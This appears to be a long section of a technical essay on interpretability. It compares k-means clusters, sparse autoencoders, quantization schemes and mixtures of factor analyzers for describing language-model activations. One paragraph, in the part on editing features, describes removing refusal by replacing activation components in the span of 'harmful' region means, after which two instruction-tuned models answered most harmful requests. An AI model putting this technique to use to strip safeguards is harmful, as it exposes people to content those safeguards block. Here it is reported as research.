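### Rare and unseen combinations

More entries also mean less data for each. In the example with colour, language and role, 100,000 activations would give each of the 200 clusters about 500 members. A separate vector for one colour could be estimated from 10,000 activations, and a separate vector for one role from 25,000.

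Suppose each activation also contains random noise, and we know its colour, language and role. The average squared error from estimating the vectors is then proportional to the number of free parameters, which is 200 for separate centroids and 17 for a sum. The sum has 19 vectors but two fewer free parameters, because adding a constant to every colour vector and subtracting it from every language or role vector leaves every sum unchanged. The centroids would therefore have about 12 times the error of the sum. An SAE must find the factors without being told them, so it may not achieve this lower error.

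If a colour, a language and a role occur independently, each in 1% of activations, a sample of one million activations would contain about 10,000 examples of each feature but only about one example of all three together.

A combination absent from the data gets no centroid, so its activation goes to the nearest existing centroid. In the example, that centroid has the right colour and language but the wrong role, and the squared error is 2. If the colour never occurred in that language, the nearest centroid would have the wrong language, and the squared error would be 8. An additive dictionary can rebuild both activations exactly if it learned each part from other combinations.

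### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose we want to change a French word's activation from red to blue while keeping its language and role. In an additive dictionary, we switch off the entry for red and switch on the one for blue. With ten colour clusters, replacing the activation with the centroid for blue gives the right colour but also replaces the language and role with averages. With 200 clusters, one centroid has the combination we want, but we can't tell which one from the code, because the cluster numbers have no relation to the features.

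We could instead subtract the red centroid from the activation and add the blue one. Both centroids contain the same average language and role, so these cancel and only the colour changes. But this treats the difference between centroids as a direction, so the description of the activation is no longer one-hot.

The RAVEL benchmark tests such edits on facts about cities and other entities. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of editing a model so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The test encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that determines which coefficients to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The "cause" score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the "isolation" score measures how well the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement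 score is the average of the two. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark that includes this task, reports that copying the whole activation fails completely because the other attributes have to stay fixed.

With one active entry, the mask can make few changes. If Paris and Tokyo are in different regions, it can switch off the entry for Paris, switch on the entry for Tokyo, do both, or do neither. If they are in the same region, it can only change the amplitude.

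Rumbelow ran the test on the dictionary with 203 regions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping an amplitude for the chosen entry:

| | Region means | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Isolation | 0.492 | 0.529 |
| Disentanglement | 0.276 | 0.290 |

Leaving the original activation unchanged would score 0 for cause and about 1 for isolation by these definitions, or 0.5 overall. The one-entry edits scored lower. Poor reconstruction may be partly responsible, since this dictionary explains only about half the variance and might lose facts about a city before any edit.

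A dictionary of 203 regions is also very small, and Rumbelow reports no SAE score from the same test. The closest figures are from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), where a Gemma Scope SAE on the same layer scored 0.706 for disentanglement and 0.676 for cause. But that SAE has about 65,000 entries, over 300 times as many as Rumbelow's dictionary, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to having only one active entry.

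High scores on RAVEL may not require meaningful entries. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some of the weights stayed at or near random values. These scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Perhaps the mask only needs many coefficients to select from. A better test would keep the dictionary size fixed and vary only the number of active entries.

Region means can support precise edits when several of them serve as directions. Rumbelow built regions from harmful and harmless prompts for two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 14, Rumbelow replaced the part of each activation that lay in the span of the harmful regions' means with the average for harmless regions, leaving the rest unchanged. The models then answered 28 and 29 of 32 harmful requests, up from none. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.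 The experiment measured only whether the models complied, so it doesn't show whether other features survived the edit.

### Dictionary or encoding

K-means might lose information because its centroids are poor dictionary entries, or because it uses only one of them at a time. Coates and Ng (2011) separated these explanations in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*. They used several methods to train dictionaries of 1,600 entries on 6-by-6-pixel image patches, then combined each dictionary with several ways of encoding new patches. A linear classifier used the resulting codes to recognise the objects in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

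Their version of vector quantization was gain-shape coding, so the one active entry had an amplitude, while sparse coding used several entries. These are the accuracies in cross-validation:

| Method that trained the dictionary | Encoded with one entry | Encoded with sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse coding | 70.8% | 78.5% |

The dictionary's training method made almost no difference. Encoding with several entries instead of one added more than seven percentage points, even when the dictionary came from vector quantization. With up to ten active entries, the same dictionary reached 76.0%. A simple rule that kept every entry whose dot product with the patch exceeded a threshold reached 78.9%. Even a dictionary of random patches reached 78.1% with this rule.

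The experiment is good evidence that a dictionary can be useful even when describing each input by a single entry is not. It doesn't show that the entries represent separate features that add up. Coates and Ng suggest that the dictionary only has to cover the space roughly, so that a few entries are close to any input and their coefficients locate it more precisely. Distances to three cities can locate a town in the same way, without being properties of the town. Coates and Ng also expect the choice of dictionary to matter more when the dictionary is small.

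### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two ways a network can spread information over many neurons. In composition, a red circle activates a neuron for red and a neuron for circles. In superposition, each neuron helps represent many unrelated things. Olah uses examples from Thorpe (1989), in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes.

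The "local" code has one neuron for each pair of shape and colour, like a one-hot dictionary. A compositional code has separate neurons for shapes and colours, so it needs fewer neurons. A dense code uses every pattern of activity, so four neurons can represent 16 coloured shapes. But each pattern again stands for a whole pair, and a linear function can't read out most colours or shapes.

Composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A set of $m$ neurons that are each on or off has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can combine freely, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ can be at most $m$. If the features never combine, each needs only one pattern, so there can be up to $2^m$ of them. Networks can mix the two strategies when only a few features are active at once, because many combinations then never occur. A k-means dictionary resembles the case where features never combine. It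 can have far more centroids than dimensions, such as 16,384 centroids in 512 dimensions, but it can't combine them.

The local code has advantages over a purely additive one. Suppose an image contains a red circle and a blue square. The additive code activates red, blue, circle and square, which is also its code for a red square and a blue circle. The local code distinguishes the two images because it has an entry for each pair.

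A neuron that reads a local code can also respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. A neuron that adds separate scores for colour and shape can't do this. The two wanted objects have the same combined score as the two unwanted ones, black + white + circle + triangle, so the wanted objects can't both be above a threshold while the unwanted ones are both below it.

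Olah also points out that a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from the activations, would detect "red" in the local code even though no neuron represents red by itself. The probe can add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. Similarly, a probe on the 200 clusters could detect a grammatical role by adding up the 50 clusters for that role. Accurate probes on region labels, such as Rumbelow's, therefore don't show that a property has its own region.

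### Do features vary independently and add up?

The counting argument assumes that features can occur in any combination. If they depend on each other, a one-hot dictionary needs fewer entries. For example, if each of 200 countries had a single language, 200 entries would cover every combination of country and language that occurs. Fewer entries can also cover most activations when some values are much more common than others. If colour, language and role were independent, and one value of each accounted for 90% of cases, a single entry would cover 73% of activations.

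Some features are clearly related in this way. *RAVEL* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that none of the methods it tested could cleanly separate a city's continent from most of its other attributes, and that country and language were also highly entangled. These attributes depend on each other in the world, so a model may gain little by representing them separately. The methods could also have missed a separation that exists. *MIB* generally found that country, continent and language could be separated, though its results for Llama 3 were weaker.

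There is reason to expect features to combine at least partly by addition, because the residual stream is a running sum. If the embedding supplies a word's colour and a later layer supplies its language, the two vectors add up. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a model needs additive structure to handle unseen combinations of concepts. They show that, under standard training and three conditions on how the model generalises, a representation must be a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They found this structure only in part in the vision models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and representations with more of it generalised better to new combinations.

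Simple addition of features can't represent which colour belongs to which shape, so a network has to record such relations in some other way. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses mechanisms that use "ID" vectors to mark two pieces of information as belonging together. A search for meaningful directions could overlook these vectors, because they refer to other information and may have no meaning of their own.

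Even if activations are sums, an SAE may not find the parts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) list the possibility that SAEs learn composed features among the limits that several projects have studied. The usual sparsity penalty can encourage composed features. In the example, separate entries of length 1 have coefficients 3, 2 and 1, for a penalty of 6. A single entry for the combination needs a coefficient of only $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.7$. An SAE with at least 200 entries could therefore give each combination its own entry, as k-means does, and reconstruct every activation perfectly with a lower penalty.

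The active entries of a real SAE can also overlap in meaning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the token "growing", for which four features of a small one-layer transformer were active. The top two both captured the "-ing" form of "grow", and another seemed to respond to verbs used with body parts. Together the four features described the word's role in the text, but they were far from the separate meanings that a compositional theory would predict. This is only one example, chosen because so few features were active.

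### Regions or directions

One reader of Heimersheim's k-means results questioned whether interpretability needs directions at all. The reader suggested that if meaning belongs to regions of the activation space, k-means is a reasonable way to find them, and it wouldn't be a problem if it outperformed SAEs. Heimersheim replied that this was the question he wanted to answer, and that it would be a major departure from mainstream interpretability research if meaning did belong to regions.

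*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a clustering explanation as dividing the space into regions that don't overlap and approximating the model's behaviour throughout each region by its behaviour at the centroid. This approximation can be wrong, and researchers can measure the error. If two activations in one region lead to very different predictions, the region leaves out something the model uses.

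Regions don't require activations to be sums, and they can capture combinations that have a special meaning. Bengio and colleagues list both natural clustering and several separately varying factors among their plausible assumptions about data. The two are compatible, so finding clusters doesn't rule out directions. In the example, the activations form 200 perfectly tight clusters, and each activation is also a sum of three parts.

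Engels's conjecture that small models cluster well because their features mostly follow individual tokens is also compatible with both views. Each activation belongs to exactly one token, so token identity is like the colour in the example, a strong feature with many mutually exclusive values. K-means could explain most of the variance by grouping activations by token and still miss weaker features of the context. To test this, researchers could replace each activation with the average for its token and compare how much variance these averages and k-means explain. If Engels is right, the token averages should explain a smaller share of the variance in larger models.

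To distinguish regions from directions, researchers could ask whether the centroids are themselves sums of shared parts. They would collect texts with known colours, languages and roles, compute the average activation $\mu_{ijk}$ for each combination, and fit

$$\mu_{ijk} \approx b + c_i + l_j + r_k$$

In the example, the fit is perfect. If the 200 averages were in unrelated places, the sum would explain only about 8% of the variance between them, because it has 16 free vectors apart from the overall mean, while separate averages have 199. A result between these values would mean that features partly add up and partly form special combinations.

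The same idea can predict a combination that was left out of the fit. For a fixed role, the average for blue in French should be close to the average for blue in English, plus the average for red in French, minus the average for red in English. If the four averages were unrelated, this prediction would have about four times the squared error of guessing the overall mean. Elman made this comparison informally when he noticed that the occurrences of one word were arranged much like those of another.

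Even if the centroids are additive, the network may not use the parts separately. To test this, researchers could add the difference between the French and English centroids for red to the activation of an English word for blue, then let the model continue. If directions are the right description, the output should switch to French and keep the colour. If only the regions matter, the edit should work only when it moves the activation into a region that the model treats as French, and moving it within a region should change little. Mixtures of factor analyzers allow both possibilities because they describe an activation by a region and its position within that region.

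## From one active element to several

Engineers who compress vectors for fast search have long described each vector with several codes, so that a short list of codes can produce many combinations.

Suppose we have $M$ codebooks of $K$ entries each and describe an activation by choosing one entry from every codebook. We store $MK$ vectors and get $K^M$ combinations. With $M = 4$ and $K = 256$, 1,024 stored vectors give about 4.3 billion combinations, and specifying one combination takes 32 bits. K-means would need about 4.3 billion centroids to represent as many outputs.

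The extra combinations help only if the activations make use of them, and this depends on how the features are arranged.

### Product quantization

*Product quantization for nearest neighbor search* (Jégou, Douze and Schmid, 2011) divides the coordinates of a vector into blocks and quantizes each block separately. An activation of 512 numbers might become four blocks of 128. K-means runs on each block, and the reconstruction joins the four chosen codes end to end.

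Encoding is easy because the blocks don't overlap. The total squared error is the sum of the block errors, so choosing the nearest code in each block gives the best combination overall. The codes are also short, so four codebooks of 256 codes with 128 numbers each take up no more space than 256 full-length centroids.

*Improved Residual Vector Quantization for High-dimensional Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2015) points out that the method works best if the blocks vary independently. If the blocks depend on one another, many combinations never occur. This is a serious problem for the residual stream, because its coordinates have no individual meaning and a feature's direction can have components in every block.

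For example, let $x = \pm 3u \pm v$ with $u = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$, which gives the four points $(4, 2)$, $(2, 4)$, $(-2, -4)$ and $(-4, -2)$. If each coordinate is a block with two codes, the best codes are 3 and −3 in both blocks. The reconstructions are $(3, 3)$ and $(-3, -3)$, with a squared error of 2 for every point. The feature along $v$ is lost, and the combinations $(3, -3)$ and $(-3, 3)$ are never the nearest to any point. If we first rotate the points by 45 degrees, each block contains one feature, and two codes per block reconstruct every point exactly.

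Some parts of a transformer divide more naturally into blocks. Tamkin and colleagues gave each attention head its own codebook, and the network already computes each head separately.

### Residual quantization

Residual quantization applies full-length codes one after another. We run k-means on the activations to get the first codebook, subtract each activation's nearest code, run k-means on the errors to get the second codebook, and so on. The reconstruction is the sum of the chosen codes. Chen, Guan and Wang proposed the method in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search by Residual Vector Quantization* (2010) for searching vectors that lack the structure product quantization needs.

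In the example with four points, the first codebook contains $(3, 3)$ and $(-3, -3)$. Each error is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, so a second codebook with these two codes removes the errors completely.

Activations from every first-level region share the second codebook, which assumes that the same corrections work in every region. This holds in the earlier example, where an activation is the sum of a colour, a language and a role. A first codebook of 10 codes represents colour, because colour has the most variance. The remainder after subtracting the colour code has the same 20 possible values for every colour, so a second codebook of 5 codes can represent language and a third of 4 codes can represent role. Together, these 19 codes reproduce all 200 combinations.

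However, this result depends on the sizes of the codebooks. If the first codebook has 256 codes, it can store all 200 combinations and leave no error for the others to correct. The error is then zero, but the model is in practice a one-hot dictionary, and none of its codes represents French on its own. Low error from several codebooks therefore doesn't show that the codes have separated the features.

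Choosing the nearest code at each step can also miss the best combination. For example, suppose the codes are single numbers, with 0 and 10 in the first codebook and −6 and 1 in the second. For $x = 4$, the nearest first code is 0 and the best correction is 1, so the result is 1, with a squared error of 9. The combination $10 - 6$ would have been exact. Additive quantization, which also sums one code per codebook, can use beam search to avoid such mistakes. Beam search keeps several promising partial combinations at each step instead of one, as *Vector Quantization for Recommender Systems* (2024) explains. Keeping two is enough to find the exact combination in this example.

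Product quantization is a special case of additive quantization in which every codebook vector is zero outside its own block. Encoding is harder in the general case, and *The Faiss library* (2024), which describes a widely used software package for vector search, reports that no practical method finds the best codes.

### Several codes from one codebook

We can also put all 1,024 codes in one codebook and add up any four of them. This gives $\binom{1024}{4}$, or about 45 billion, possible sets, ten times as many as with four separate codebooks. Codebook Features sums codes this way within each codebook when several are active.

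| Method | Stored vectors | Numbers stored, $d = 512$ | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1,024 | 524,288 | 1,024 |
| Product quantization, 4 blocks | 1,024 of length 128 | 131,072 | 4.3 billion |
| Residual quantization, 4 steps | 1,024 | 524,288 | 4.3 billion |
| Any 4 codes from one codebook | 1,024 | 524,288 | 45 billion |

A single codebook suits features that can occur in any combination, while separate codebooks suit features that come in sets of alternatives, such as languages, because exactly one code from each set is active. Separate codebooks work less well for a feature that is usually absent, because its codebook needs an extra code for "none of these".

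None of the methods in the table has amplitudes. Matching pursuit adds them to the step-by-step approach. At each step, it finds the dictionary entry whose dot product with the remaining error is largest, adds that entry to the reconstruction at its best amplitude, and subtracts the scaled entry from the error. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this procedure as the encoder of an SAE.

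Matching pursuit can avoid a mistake that occurs when an encoder scores all entries at once. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1, 0, 0)$, the near-duplicate $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$, and $(0, 0, 1)$, and the activation is $(3, 0, 2)$. The dot products are 3, 2.88 and 2, so keeping the top two selects both near-duplicates and misses the third coordinate. Matching pursuit chooses the first entry, subtracts its contribution to leave $(0, 0, 2)$, and then chooses the third. A TopK SAE's encoder weights needn't equal the dictionary entries, so it might learn weights that avoid this mistake. The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) was designed for features arranged in levels, with little interference between levels but some overlap within one.

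### Sums without amplitudes

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) removed the amplitudes from several kinds of sparse coder to find out how much they matter. After the TopK step, their encoder sets every positive coefficient to 1, so the output is a sum of fixed codes. Another version divides the entries into $k$ equal groups and keeps only the highest-scoring entry in each, much as additive quantization picks one entry from each codebook.

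Quirke and colleagues used a transcoder in most of their tests. It predicts an MLP block's output from its input, and they added a linear connection from input to output. On SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, removing amplitudes increased the next-token loss. The average entry was as easy to interpret as before or easier, but the binary version was often less interpretable when the researchers weighted entries by how often each was active. At one layer, the binary version's most frequent entry was active on over half of all tokens, while no entry in the version with amplitudes was active on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that information from weak activations moved into the very frequent entries.

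Grouping did better than the coder with amplitudes on a test of how well a few entries can identify a concept. With 32 active entries, the grouped version scored 0.1 to 7.3 points higher at four layers. So a sum of codes can be useful for recognising concepts even though it describes the activations less accurately.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Another way to go beyond one code is to keep a single region and describe the activation's position inside it. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers, or MFA, a statistical model from the 1990s. It approximates an activation as

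$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are $R$ directions that belong to this region, and $z$ contains $R$ continuous coordinates. With $R = 10$, one region and ten coordinates are active. The coordinates are not sparse, as all ten are normally non-zero.

The full model is a recipe for generating activations. It picks region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, and adds independent noise to each coordinate of $x$, with variances in a diagonal matrix $\Psi$ that all regions share. Activations from region $k$ then have covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. For a given activation, the probability that it came from region $k$ is

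$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. These probabilities make the assignment soft, since an activation can belong partly to several regions. The estimate of its coordinates in region $k$ is

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k)$$

Suppose two regions in a plane have equal $\pi_k$, noise variance 1 and one direction each. Region A has its centre at $(0, 0)$ and direction $(4, 0)$, and region B has its centre at $(6, 0)$ and direction $(0, 4)$. The activation $(3.5, 0)$ is closer to B's centre, so k-means would reconstruct it as $(6, 0)$, with a squared error of 6.25. But A extends much further than B along the first axis, so the activation has a 94% probability of belonging to A. Its coordinate along A's direction is $14/17 \approx 0.82$,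 which gives the reconstruction $(3.29, 0)$ and a squared error of 0.04.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such models on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and $R = 10$. They set the initial centres by running k-means on 4 million activations. They then used gradient descent on 100 million activations to adjust the centres, directions, noise and region probabilities together to make the data as likely as possible. Starting the centres from random vectors took more steps and often gave poor solutions.

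The directions within a region are not unique. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves doesn't change the covariance, so the data determine the ten-dimensional subspace but not the axes within it. We therefore have no more reason to treat one coordinate of $z$ as a feature than to treat one coordinate of the residual stream as a feature.

The regions also don't share directions. For the example with 10 colours, an MFA could use one region per colour. The language and role then vary in $4 + 3 = 7$ dimensions within each region, so it would store 10 centres and 70 directions. These 80 vectors are fewer than the 200 centroids of a one-hot dictionary but more than the 19 entries of an additive one. The MFA would also have to learn the difference between French and English separately in each region.

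### What the regions contain

Some regions cover one word in different settings, while others cover a broad topic. A region of Llama centred on "National" had directions that separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Another region covered film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards that region's centre made words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, and moving it along one of the region's directions did the same for "fantasy", "realms" and "RPG".

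Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Engels had guessed that clusters in small models mostly follow individual tokens, and the broader regions in Llama, the larger model, fit that guess. But the two models also differ in design, so comparing them isn't enough to test it.

Many concepts cover several regions. A language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and rated 61% as sharing a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Without the same ratings for randomly chosen regions, we can't tell how much of this overlap is due to the regions being close together. If closeness does contribute, a region's neighbours provide information about its meaning that its number alone does not.

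### Ten coordinates or more regions

Shafran and colleagues compared mean squared errors on Wikipedia text for MFAs, k-means with the same number of regions, and public SAEs:

| Layer | K-means, 1K | K-means, 32K | MFA, 1K | MFA, 32K | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
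| Llama, 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

At every layer, an MFA with 1,000 regions did at least as well as k-means with 32,000 centroids, to the precision of the table. Adding ten local coordinates thus helped about as much as using 32 times as many centroids, and the MFA stored only about a third as many vectors. However, its descriptions are longer, because it adds ten continuous numbers to the label, while using 32 times as many centroids adds only five bits.

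The SAEs had the lower error only at Gemma's layer 6 and Llama's layer 22, although Shafran and colleagues write that they always did. At Gemma's layer 18, the largest MFA had slightly lower error than the SAE. At Llama's layer 8, even k-means with 1,000 centroids had less than a third of the SAE's error. A difference this large could come from a problem with that SAE or with how its input was scaled, so it is weak evidence for regions.

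### Separating the centroids from the coordinates

The most informative test uses the MIB benchmark. It edits a city's continent, language or country, as in RAVEL, and also a pointer to the answer's position in a multiple-choice list. A learned mask again selects which components to copy from one activation to another.

On Gemma, Shafran and colleagues also repeated the test with only the centroids available to the mask, and with a single factor analyzer that has no separate regions:

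| Method, Gemma-2-2B | Continent | Language | Country | Answer pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |
| PCA | 70.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 77.9 |
| MFA | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| MFA, centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| One factor analyzer | Same as MFA | Same as MFA | Same as MFA | 35.0 |
| DAS (learned from the task) | 84.2 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 92.0 |

Removing the ten or twenty local coordinates and keeping only the region's centre made almost no difference for facts about cities, but it reduced accuracy from 80% to 39% for the answer pointer. A model may represent cities on different continents as separate groups, while a small shift in the activation for the same question is enough to point to a different answer.

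These results don't settle whether regions or directions are the right description. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer, which has no regions, did as well as the whole mixture, so directions alone were also enough.

PCA has no regions and reached 77.9% on the pointer task, so the task does not seem to require both centroids and local coordinates, even though either alone scored below 40%. On Llama, PCA scored 74.3%, higher than the MFA's 70.5%. The single factor analyzer had only 25 or 50 directions, which may explain its failure better than the lack of regions. A fairer test would give it as many directions as PCA.

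The MFAs also had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAEs were general-purpose dictionaries. Shafran and colleagues trained new, small MFAs, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for the pointer task, and reported the best settings. The MFA's lead of 4 to 15 points on Gemma may therefore partly reflect a better match to the data. Training SAEs of a similar size on the same examples would separate this from the effect of local geometry.

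### Steering with centres

To steer a model with a region, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way towards the region's centre:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

They let the models continue the words "I think that" and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well each text matched the region's description and how fluent it was. For each of 250 randomly chosen regions or SAE entries per setting, they tried 15 strengths and kept the best result. The MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAE on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although it did worse at one of Llama's two layers. Larger MFAs did not consistently score higher. Naming the topic in the prompt worked better than the SAEs, the MFAs or directions computed from example texts.

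On Gemma's layer 18, adding the centre to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it halved the average score, from 0.24 to 0.12. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a centre represents a position and not a direction. The score may instead have dropped because every centre contains the offset that all activations share, so adding a centre doubles that offset. Subtracting the overall mean from the centre first, as Rumbelow does, would distinguish between these explanations.

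The scores also depend on the descriptions. Shafran and colleagues wrote new ones for the regions but took the SAE entries' descriptions from a public database. An entry can steer strongly towards something its description misses, and the earlier AxBench results showed that the described entry is often not the best one for its concept. The MFA's advantage came entirely from matching descriptions better, since its texts were slightly less fluent on average.

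### Comparing the interpretable shares

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each description a person can understand. They write the reconstruction as a sum of parts $v_i$ and compute

$$\mathrm{IF} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of interpretable parts. The average over 50 activations per method was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

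An SAE reconstruction has one part per active entry. A language model judged whether each entry's existing description was relevant to the token in its context. An MFA reconstruction has two parts, the centre $\mu_k$ and the local offset $W_k \hat z_k$. For the offset, students looked at the ten activations nearest to it within the region and the ten furthest away. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with the nearest ten that was absent or much weaker in the furthest ten.

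The SAE test is harder to pass because a specific description written in advance has to fit a new token. An SAE entry with a clear meaning fails if its description is poor. A local offset can't fail this way in the MFA test, because it has no prior description and people look for any concept that fits the examples in front of them. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators answered a similarly open question about clusters in BERT.

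The formula may also favour the MFA because it weights parts by length. Suppose the centre has length 50 and the local offset has length 10. If every centre is interpretable and no local offset is, the share is still $50/60$, or 83%. Part of the centre's length comes from an offset common to all activations. SAEs usually put this common offset in a separate bias vector, which doesn't count as an active entry.

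The figures of 0.96 and 0.29 reflect a real difference in the number of parts a reader has to consider, since an SAE may use dozens of entries for one token. But they don't show that an MFA is three times as interpretable. The MFA's local offset combines ten unnamed coordinates and may contain several features at once. The same test could apply to both methods if judges compared examples with similar and very different values of each part, including each SAE coefficient, and the lengths excluded the shared mean.

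### Small SAEs as a clustering method

MFAs add continuous coordinates to clusters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* instead uses SAEs so small that they resemble clustering. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to list the kinds of reasoning steps in models trained to think through problems in writing. They averaged the activations in each of about 430,000 sentences and trained TopK SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 entries and three active at a time.

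They call the method subspace clustering. Apart from the fixed offset, each sentence's reconstruction lies in a subspace spanned by three entries, and sentences with the same three entries share a subspace. To name an entry, they gave a language model 100 of the sentences that activated the entry most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. The quality of the categories levelled off at about 10 to 20 entries. For one SAE with 15 entries, a person who independently named the categories agreed at least partly with 14 of the model's labels. The person tended to name the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while the model named the reasoning step, such as applying a known formula.

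The small dictionaries were also stable. Across five random seeds, 93% of the entries had a match with a cosine above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. But Venhoff and colleagues found that the entries within one small SAE were often very similar, with cosines near 1. If that was true of this SAE, some matches above 0.7 could easily occur by chance. Comparing the cosines of matched entries with those of unmatched entries would show how stable the categories are.

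After training, they used only the most active entry as the label for a sentence or token. One experiment tested whether these labels matter for behaviour. An ordinary language model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the version trained to reason was used to find where the two disagreed about the next token. At those points, they added one of 5 to 15 steering vectors, chosen according to the label. For two model pairs trained by reinforcement learning, this steering closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy. With randomly chosen labels, it closed only 20–28%, so a single label contained information useful for choosing the next step.

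### When is an SAE a clustering method?

A TopK SAE divides activations into regions, one for each set of active entries. These regions are useful as clusters only if the same sets recur often. With 15 entries and three active, there are 455 possible sets, so 430,000 sentences give an average of about 945 per set. An SAE with 3,072 entries and 32 active has about $2^{253}$ possible sets. Unless a few sets are extremely common, nearly every activation will have its own set, and the regions will not summarize the data.

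Using only the top entry gives 15 groups instead of 455, but it also discards two coefficients, which does little harm if they are small. The top entry describes the sentence fairly well when the coefficients are 5, 0.5 and 0.3. If they are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, a small change in them could give the sentence a different label, even though its reconstruction from all three entries would barely change.

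We can check this by reconstructing the activations from the top entry alone and measuring how much explained variance is lost. If little is lost, the SAE is close to the gain-shape version of k-means, and k-means with the same number of clusters should give similar groups. If much is lost, the sentences combine several kinds of reasoning, and the single label doesn't show this. This can happen even with a small dictionary. The dictionary for colour, language and role has only 19 entries, but the label from its top entry would name only the colour.
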